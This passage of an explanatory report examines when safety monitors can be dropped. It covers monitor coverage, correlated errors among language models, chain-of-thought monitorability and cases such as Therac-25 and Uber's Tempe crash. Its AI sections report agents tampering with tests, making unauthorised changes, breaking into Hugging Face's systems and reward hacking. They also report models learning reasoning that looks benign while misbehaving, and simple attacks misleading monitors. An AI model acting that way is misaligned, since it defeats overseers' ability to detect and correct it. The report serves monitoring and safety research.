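Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every version of the driver was safer with the monitor than without it. Even at stage 5, the monitor prevented more than half of the crashes. They also conclude that a coverage figure measured on one version can't be reused for the next, so engineers have to test the driver and monitor together after every change. That is much more work than testing them separately.

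The first lesson comes partly from the experiment's design, in which the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. In real traffic, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a driver that learned bold but safe manoeuvres might trigger the braking more often. The false alarm rate was between 0.4% and 1%. If that counts each of the simulator's ten steps per second, the monitor gave roughly two to six needless alerts a minute, more than passengers would tolerate.

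The car was also immature, crashing every few kilometres even at its best. Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. They present the results as proof that the effect can happen, and say that a safety argument can't assume it is rare.

The same thing could happen to the coding agent. Suppose a new version makes five unauthorised changes a year instead of ten, and the five that disappeared were all ones the monitor used to catch. The monitor now catches three and misses two, so its coverage is 60%. Customers still suffer two harmful changes a year, as before. If the developer removes the monitor because the agent has improved, customers will suffer five.

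In financial terms, however, the result favours removing the monitor. At $20,000 per change, it now saves $60,000 a year rather than the $80,000 predicted by the old coverage figure, so its value can fall faster than the failure rate. A developer in this position might do better to replace the monitor with one designed for the remaining failures.

Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the driver on the monitor's alerts would make the loss of coverage worse, but they did not test this. It would matter to an AI developer that collects whatever its monitor flags and trains the next version not to do it, because that version might improve mainly on failures the monitor can already detect.

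For similar reasons, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the system's wrong outputs it detects. Much research instead tests whether monitors can spot inputs unlike the training data. Some unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and systems also make mistakes on familiar ones. The best image classifier in the survey was wrong on about 9% of test images drawn from the same source as its training images. A monitor that alerted only when the coding agent opened an unusual codebase would similarly miss any unauthorised change in an ordinary one.

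### Separately written programs with the same faults

The driver and its monitor worked in completely different ways. A cheaper approach is to have two systems do the same job and raise an alarm when their answers differ. This works if the two rarely make the same mistake, and engineers once assumed that programs written by separate teams rarely would. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

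Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from one specification, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

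On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. That is about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected from the programs' individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Individual pairs differed widely from the average. Program 3 was right on 99.8% of all inputs, but it failed on 94 of the 97 inputs where program 25, from the other university, failed. As a monitor for program 25, it would have been certain to expose only three failures. It could have exposed the other 94 only where its wrong output differed from program 25's. Program 24 failed 260 times but shared no failures with any of the nine programs from the other university, so any of the nine would have exposed all 260. A program's overall error rate is therefore almost no guide to how well it can check another program.

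About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes.

Knight and Leveson suggest another possible cause of shared mistakes, besides the uneven difficulty that the reliability models describe. Compilers and ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, an agent and a monitor that have both been thoroughly tested could share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes, even though each makes fewer.

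The experiment used a single problem and short programs, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to others. They conclude only that a second program may add less than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. The method was too expensive for most software at the time, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Those programs may vary less than the students' programs did, because language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

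### Correlated mistakes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared every pair of models in two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among the questions that both models got wrong, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
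| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not measured |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Choosing a monitor from another company helps a little. But two very accurate models from different companies can make more similar mistakes than two mediocre models from the same one. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, at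 about 0.65 on average, though such ratings are subjective.

These figures show how alike two models' answers are when both are wrong, not how often that happens. Better models get fewer questions wrong, so the total number of shared mistakes can fall even as the remaining mistakes become more alike. Faulty answer keys could also explain some of the pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will record a shared mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, and it is plausible because audits have found plenty of faulty grading in coding benchmarks.

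In an earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers.

More recent models behave similarly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

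The same results show more potential for monitoring than for voting. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6%. The best model was wrong on 9.5%. A monitor that raised an alert whenever any other model disagreed with the best one would therefore catch at least 83% of the best model's mistakes. It would also raise false alarms, because the weaker models would disagree on many questions that the best model gets right.

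All of this evidence comes from tests with short answers. A monitor that reads the coding agent's transcript has a different job. It only has to notice that the agent altered something it shouldn't have, not write the database migration itself. Shared misconceptions would matter most where the agent misreads the user's request as permitting a change, because a monitor that misreads the request the same way would approve the change.

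### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another. To test how shared mistakes distort the grades, Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key and marking the other models against it. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

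In an example with invented numbers, a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The judge is also wrong on 100 of those 200, and on 60 of them it chooses the same wrong answer as the system. It therefore passes 60 mistakes and catches 140, a coverage of 70%. If the judge is also wrong on 20 questions that the system got right, it raises 20 false alarms. It then estimates the system's accuracy at 84%, when the true figure is 80%.

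The judge in this example need not favour the system. Kim and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues and by Wataoka and colleagues on *self-preferencing*, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, and suggest that it may extend to other models in the same family. Favouritism and shared misconceptions need different remedies. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but a judge with the same misconception as the author would still accept the mistake. Shared misconceptions may partly explain why agents' reviews of finished code were so overconfident in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, where the reviewer was another copy of the same model.

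Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it judges, using questions with known answers. Terrosi and colleagues similarly conclude that coverage in their simulated car depends on the particular pair of system and monitor. The coding agent's developer would therefore have to remeasure coverage after changing either one, even if the new monitor was a better model.

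### Testing a monitor with constructed transcripts

Like the coding agent's developer, AI companies have too few real failures to measure coverage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains how OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring of the AI agents that their staff use. The companies create *synthetic attacks*, transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take, and check whether the monitor flags them.

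GovAI argues that outsiders can't tell from the published results how effective the monitoring is. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the constructed transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic doesn't say how often that happens. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but that would be weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

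The number of employee reports matters too. If there were 30 and the monitor flagged them all, its miss rate on cases that obvious could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three.

The following example uses invented figures to show how much the omissions could matter. The coding agent's developer announces that its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all attacks left |
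|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 98% | 98% |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 88% |
| It survives later filters and reaches a person | 85% | 75% |
| The reviewer recognises the problem and escalates it | 90% | 67% |
| This happens in time to prevent harm | 90% | 61% |

The announced figure is 90%, but coverage is 61%. GovAI asks companies to publish the figures an outsider would need to calculate coverage: the share of output they monitor in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Its last recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the detection figures mean little otherwise.

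Resemblance is the hardest of these to check because nobody has examples of harm that an agent hasn't yet done. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) examines how the measured miss rate of a former OpenAI production monitor varies with the kind of attack evaluators choose.

Coverage gaps can also begin when developers decide what each monitor will check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that running the best monitors on everything is very expensive, so developers often use cheap ones broadly and reserve strong ones for activity that looks risky. Risky activity that the sorting rules misjudge as safe goes to a weaker monitor. A METR assessor who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found that the company's monitoring didn't cover some kinds of agent activity at all, and that simple attacks reliably misled the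 monitors. High average coverage can still leave out dangerous activity. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests from which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some tests use misbehaviour that a developer has already seen. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known *reward hacks*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly, and that the monitors reliably detected about 90% of them. These tests are more realistic than tests that use invented attacks, but they cover only the kinds of cheating that someone has discovered.

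OpenAI has also published results from real use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If we assume 20 million sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 7 million on the rate of such behaviour, provided the monitor would recognise every case. If it would recognise only one in ten, the limit is about one in 700,000. We can't estimate the monitor's detection rate from these results, so the limit still depends on the tests with synthetic attacks.

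### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor that can read an agent's written reasoning, which researchers call its *chain of thought*, may find out what the agent intends as well as what it did. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps. They define *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. It depends on both the agent and the monitor, so clear reasoning in French isn't monitorable if the monitor can't read French.

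Their score is

share of real cases flagged × share of harmless cases passed

A perfect monitor scores 1, one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score leaves out how common the behaviour is so that researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it can't show whether a monitor is worth running. The coding agent's monitor would score well, at about 0.8 (0.8 × 0.999), even though it raises more than 1,200 false alarms for every real case.

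Guan and colleagues needed cases in which they knew the truth, and they obtained them in three ways:

- They changed something in a task, observed that the agent's behaviour changed, and asked whether the monitor could find the reason.
- They set mathematics and physics problems with only a few possible routes to the answer, and asked whether the monitor could tell which one the agent had taken.
- They created situations where the result reveals what the agent did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the agent's work passes all the tests, the agent must have tampered with something.

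With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final answers did moderately at best. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning made agents easier to monitor. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than other companies' models, but the monitor was also an OpenAI model, which may have helped it interpret them.

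Developers can improve monitoring in several ways. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power overall. Giving a weak monitor more time to think also improved its results, especially when it could see the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies helped too. A developer could therefore use a cheaper or older model to monitor a stronger agent, which might reduce the mistakes they share, but much of the monitor's success would depend on the agent's reasoning staying readable.

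That makes the monitor less independent, because it relies partly on the agent's own account, much as the Airbus warning system relied on fuel computers that had stopped working properly. Guan and colleagues reply that the reasoning doesn't have to be a complete or faithful record of how the model reached its decision, as long as the monitor can predict the behaviour from it. This is a fair answer for the behaviours they tested, but those had to occur often enough to count. Guan and colleagues point out that better-behaved models may leave too few cases of misbehaviour to test monitors on. They hope that results on harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, can stand in for the missing cases, and their data on current models give this some support.

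Training can also make reasoning less readable. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good while still misbehaving. Guan and colleagues trained some models this way, and their tests detected that the models had become harder to monitor. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards results, did not make models materially harder to monitor at the scale of the leading models they studied.

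OpenAI has since disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still aims to avoid such grading because it expects enough of it to make the reasoning less useful to monitors.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its models' reasoning had become less readable with GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. The earlier finding about reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily hold for later models, just as coverage at stage 2 did not predict coverage of the simulated car at stage 5. A developer that replaces its agent with one whose reasoning is less readable could lose coverage without changing the monitor, even if the new agent makes fewer mistakes. The developer can measure the worst-case loss by running the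 monitor on actions alone, which Guan and colleagues include as the baseline for a future in which models no longer reason in words.

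## Case reports: safety-critical systems where a check was removed or relaxed

Hospitals, carmakers and airlines have had to decide how many checks to keep on systems they trusted. Unlike laboratory experiments, their records show what happened over years of real use.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling in late 1982. Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

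The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which passed through a filter that absorbed most of its energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The danger was that the strong beam might fire with the filter out of place.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protection. Leveson and Turner note that more companies were making this choice, either because they thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense or because they trusted software more than hardware.

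AECL had little evidence for that trust. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine. The company's quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested it for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. A 1983 safety analysis was, in effect, AECL's internal capability model. It assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors and left out any that remained, the kind of failure that later hurt people. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

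In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the software checked for edits only while setting the first magnet. If an operator corrected the mode later in those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

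The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose. The operator was used to the machine stopping for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. Operators had learned to ignore malfunction messages because so many were false alarms. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

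The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the error. After a second patient received an overdose three weeks later, he and the operator repeated what she had typed until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The malfunction depended on typing speed. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

AECL could have started looking much earlier. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It changed the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that December, the hospital asked AECL whether the machine could have caused them. AECL said it could not have, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement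 was one reason the staff had not believed there was an overdose.

Any developer who uses reported failures to test a prediction risks trusting the prediction so much that they explain away the reports that contradict it. AECL's estimate seemed to hold after each accident because the company didn't count the accident as evidence against it.

### A good record that belonged partly to the interlocks

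The Therac-20 had the same bug but had never injured anyone. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the bug after he heard about the accidents in Tyler. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using his Therac-20, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then disappeared for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Some of those corrections triggered the bug, and the hardware stopped the beam.

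The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected the combination of its software and its interlocks. AECL reused parts of that software, including the fault, in a machine without the interlocks that had protected against it. The quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the two machines shared this code.

Fuses had been blowing since the Chicago centre acquired its machine, and anyone who had investigated why could have found the bug before it hurt a patient. For the coding agent, the equivalent of the blown fuses would be a log of the commands that a blocking monitor has stopped.

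Several people asked AECL for an independent check before the accidents in Tyler. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position in September 1985. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL agreed to add it in the corrective plan it completed in July 1987, along with a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain every dangerous software problem was gone, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. He could say this because an interlock that measures the turntable's position works no matter why the turntable is in the wrong place.

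Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on one cause. They also criticise AECL's programming practices, its failure to follow up reports and its unrealistic risk estimates. The missing interlocks might never have mattered if the software had been better, but AECL had no good way of knowing whether it was good enough. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson still found that engineers had great confidence in software and that software often controlled the hardware backups.

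### Uber's crash in Tempe

Uber tested its self-driving system on Volvo XC90 cars, which came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source is the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

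Uber had set Volvo's safety features to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the car's brake unit had no way to prioritize between the systems if both sent commands.

Uber's system did not fully replace what Uber had switched off. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the system delayed braking for one second, in case the danger was a false alarm or the human operator took over. If the car couldn't avoid the crash after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

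Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take control, and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

Nobody thought the driving system was finished, and Uber relied on the operator to watch it. But the company's experience must have looked reassuring. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test car.

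Uber's automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It changed its classification of her several times, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each change erased the history of her movement, so the system could not predict where she was going. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

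With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system recognised an emergency, then waited out its built-in one-second delay before responding. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to react.

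Volvo simulated what its factory system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

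Uber turned off the factory braking, which is less risky when two people are watching the road, and removed one of those people, which is less risky when the car can brake for itself. It also designed its own system to leave the hardest emergencies to the operator. The NTSB points out that the effect of removing one safeguard depends on what the remaining ones can do. A developer that reduces monitoring of the coding agent should therefore check what else has changed since somebody last judged the monitor unnecessary, such as the number of people who review the agent's code.

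Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the factory braking on and two people in each car. Its engineers had changed the frequency of their radars and worked out with Volvo which braking command had priority. They had also removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in braking for false alarms at the new top speed of 25 miles per hour. They had solved the technical problems that had justified turning off the factory braking in at most nine months.

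### Whether a backup makes people careless

One argument for removing a monitor is that people take less care when they think something will catch their mistakes. A programmer who knows that a monitor reads every transcript may stop reading the coding agent's changes. If people relax enough, the monitor could make the system less safe overall.

The Therac-25 accidents give some support to the argument that people take less care when they believe there is a backup. The operator in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. She therefore did not treat the machine's errors as dangerous. But much of that backup did not exist. Her carelessness came from what her instructors had told her, and removing more safety mechanisms would not have made her more careful.

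The Tempe crash fits less well with the argument that backups make people careless. The operator had neither factory braking nor a colleague in the car to back her up, so by that argument she should have been unusually alert. Instead, she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept her phone. A single crash can't show how she would have behaved with a backup, but it does show that removing backups is not enough to keep a person attentive.

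The NTSB traces her distraction to *automation complacency*, in which people stop paying close attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. In this account, the system's reliability makes people careless whether or not there is a backup. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. A human monitor's coverage may therefore fall as the system improves. The simulated car's monitor also lost coverage as the system improved in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, but for a different reason.

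A second person can also make the first one more careful. The NTSB suggests that the second operator in Uber's cars reminded the driver of their responsibilities. Uber already had cameras pointing at its operators. Supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, but they had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a supervisor a report when the operator looks away for several seconds.

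A backup can be worth having even if it does make people less careful. Suppose an operator working alone notices 80% of dangers, and an automatic backup would catch 60% of those the operator misses. Without the backup, 20% of dangers get through. With it, the figure is 40% of whatever the operator misses. The operator would have to start missing more than half of all dangers before the backup did more harm than good:

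(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

The backup's 60% may change if the operator starts missing different dangers, so the operator and backup need to be tested together. But the argument against backups holds only if the operator becomes much less attentive and the backup is weak, and neither accident provides evidence of both.

### Letting twin-engine airliners fly farther from airports

US rules long required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport unless the regulator gave special permission. The rule was based on the premise that these aircraft were less safe than those with three or four engines (Federal Aviation Administration, 2003). In the 1980s, airlines began flying new, very reliable twin-engine aircraft and wanted more direct routes over oceans. This led to a system of permissions, called ETOPS, that let these aircraft fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and later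 180 minutes or more.

The evidence was how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K* sets the limit for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over 12 months across the world fleet of each aircraft-engine combination. The trade publication Defense Daily reported that the limit for 180 minutes is 0.02 and that the fleet had achieved 0.01.

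A simple calculation shows why a lower shutdown rate can justify a longer distance. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, and suppose that the engines fail independently. On an eight-hour flight, two engines run for 16 hours in total, so the chance that one shuts down is about 16r. The other engine must then keep running for up to T hours until the aircraft lands. The chance of losing both is at most about

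16r × T × r = 16 × T × r²

The risk increases in proportion to the distance from an airport, but in proportion to the square of the shutdown rate.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Farthest distance from an airport | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 hour | 1 in 25 million flights |
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 1 in 52 million flights |
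| 0.01 | 3 hours | 1 in 208 million flights |

By this calculation, an aircraft with the better engines is safer three hours from an airport than one with the worse engines is one hour away.

The weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. On the A340 that lost power on its way to London, a single fault affected two engines. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines of a twin-engine plane could cause a similar problem. If an airline's engine shutdown rate exceeds the limit, the FAA requires it to review its whole operation for common causes and systematic errors. The airline must also investigate individual events that put a flight at risk and report its findings.

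For a small airline, the limit can set off a false alarm. If two twin-engine aircraft each fly 4,000 hours a year, their engines run for a total of 16,000 hours, and a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.06 per 1,000 engine hours. But the airline only has to carry out a review, so a false alarm is much less disruptive than it would be if the aircraft were grounded.

Airlines normally had to build up a record before they received permission. The FAA (2003) describes the usual minimum as 250,000 engine-hours in the world fleet, and at least a year of flying at 120 minutes before moving to 180. Shutdowns of a single engine were a warning sign that happened often enough to measure. An engine type exactly at the 0.05 limit would have about 12 in 250,000 hours. Losing both engines was so rare that waiting to see how often it happened would have taken far too long.

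In 1994, the FAA set conditions under which Boeing's new 777 could receive permission for 180 minutes as soon as it entered service, without that record. This is closer to what an AI developer wants when it asks people to trust a forecast for a new model. The rule, reproduced in a training sheet from the aviation trade association ARSA (2023), requires manufacturers that take this route to run an early problem-reporting system for the first 250,000 engine-hours. For twin-engine aircraft, the system must then continue until the shutdown rate is at or below the limit and the FAA finds the rate stable. Even after that, the FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* requires airlines to keep monitoring their engines. The FAA also requires manufacturers to send airlines the service information needed to keep the fleet's rate within its limit.

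The relaxation appears to have worked. Shutdown rates fell well below the required level, and the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made the arrangement permanent in regulation. Regulators relaxed a restriction on where aircraft could fly but kept monitoring the engines, because that was how they knew the relaxation was still safe. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to let it work on more important databases after a good year while continuing to count its unauthorised changes, so ETOPS is a weaker precedent for a developer who wants to stop counting them.

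### Waymo without a driver

Waymo, a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, removed the human driver and opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. It trusted its driving software, and it had already used the drivers to collect evidence about what would happen without them.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Schwall and colleagues at the company, covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators on board. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The cars were in 18 real collisions or minor contacts, one of them with nobody at the wheel, and the simulations added 29 that the operators had prevented. AECL could have learned about its bug in much the same way, from the blown fuses on the Therac-20.

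In a later peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. Estimates for human drivers also depend on how many minor crashes go unreported, though differences this large are hard to explain by reporting alone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a comparison of deaths would require about five times the distance.

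Other checks remained after Waymo removed the safety driver. Remote staff can give guidance when a car requests it in a confusing situation, and federal rules require the company to report crashes. Neither check was likely to reveal a traffic violation if the car hit nothing and did not request guidance.

In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found that Waymo's cars were driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cameras installed on the buses to catch human drivers had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. The district said five of them happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall in December to correct the software across its fleet.

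Even accurate crash figures would not have revealed this problem, because no child had been hurt. The cameras detected it because they measured something other than crashes. They were independent of Waymo, which had not built them, chosen what they recorded, paid for them or decided who saw the results. Their recordings also showed that the company's first repair had not worked. The case supports both removing the human driver, since the software seems to do that job better, and keeping outside checks on the software.

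### A sepsis alarm that hospitals took on trust

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's records and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy. The hospitals had relied on Epic's own figures instead of an independent test, though nobody had removed an existing check.

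Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

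Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183, or 7%, who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. A monitor's overall accuracy can therefore overstate what it adds if the people it supports already catch the same cases.

Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had developed the model using billing codes and the time at which doctors began to act, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later studied the model at Michigan, looking only at predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood test for infection. Those predictions ranked patients about as well as chance. The model seems to have been relying on signs of the doctors' own suspicions in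 the records, so its warnings weren't independent of the people it was supposed to help.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. A model that ranks patients poorly can still be useful in some settings. In a randomised trial in one emergency department, patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts. In 2022, Epic released a revised version with a different definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training makes the model fit each hospital better, but it also means that a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another, so each hospital needs its own test.

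### Why disasters dominate the record

Case reports can overstate how often removing a check leads to disaster. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate accidents, but no agency investigates a company that removes a check and then has an ordinary year. Suppose 1,000 companies each remove a monitor, and ten of them have a disaster. Investigators write up all ten, while five of the other companies publish an account of how well it went. In those 15 reports, two-thirds of removals ended in disaster, when the real figure was 1%.

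Case reports also describe the benefits of a missing check better than its drawbacks. Volvo simulated how its braking would have worked on the night of the Uber crash, but nobody reported simulating Uber's other 50,000 trips along that route to see how often the same braking would have stopped the car for no reason. The braking probably would have saved a life, but the accident report can't show whether that benefit would have outweighed the unnecessary stops.

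Case reports can also make removing a check look safer than it was, because some harm is never reported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. The agency did not learn of the first Therac-25 overdose until after the accidents in Tyler, almost a year later. Companies may also publish successful relaxations because they want people to know about them, as with Waymo's crash comparisons.

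The evidence can be limited even for famous accidents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and managed its software. She and Turner had to infer much of this from letters and court documents. Such details often stay private because of fear of lawsuits or lost business.

These cases can show that an interlock can hide a fault for years, for example, but not how often that happens. ETOPS comes closest to providing a rate, because airlines record the hours their engines run normally as well as the shutdowns. To produce similar evidence about AI monitors, developers would have to register each removal on the day they made it, before anyone knew the outcome.

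## The record of deployed AI: who found the errors developers had missed

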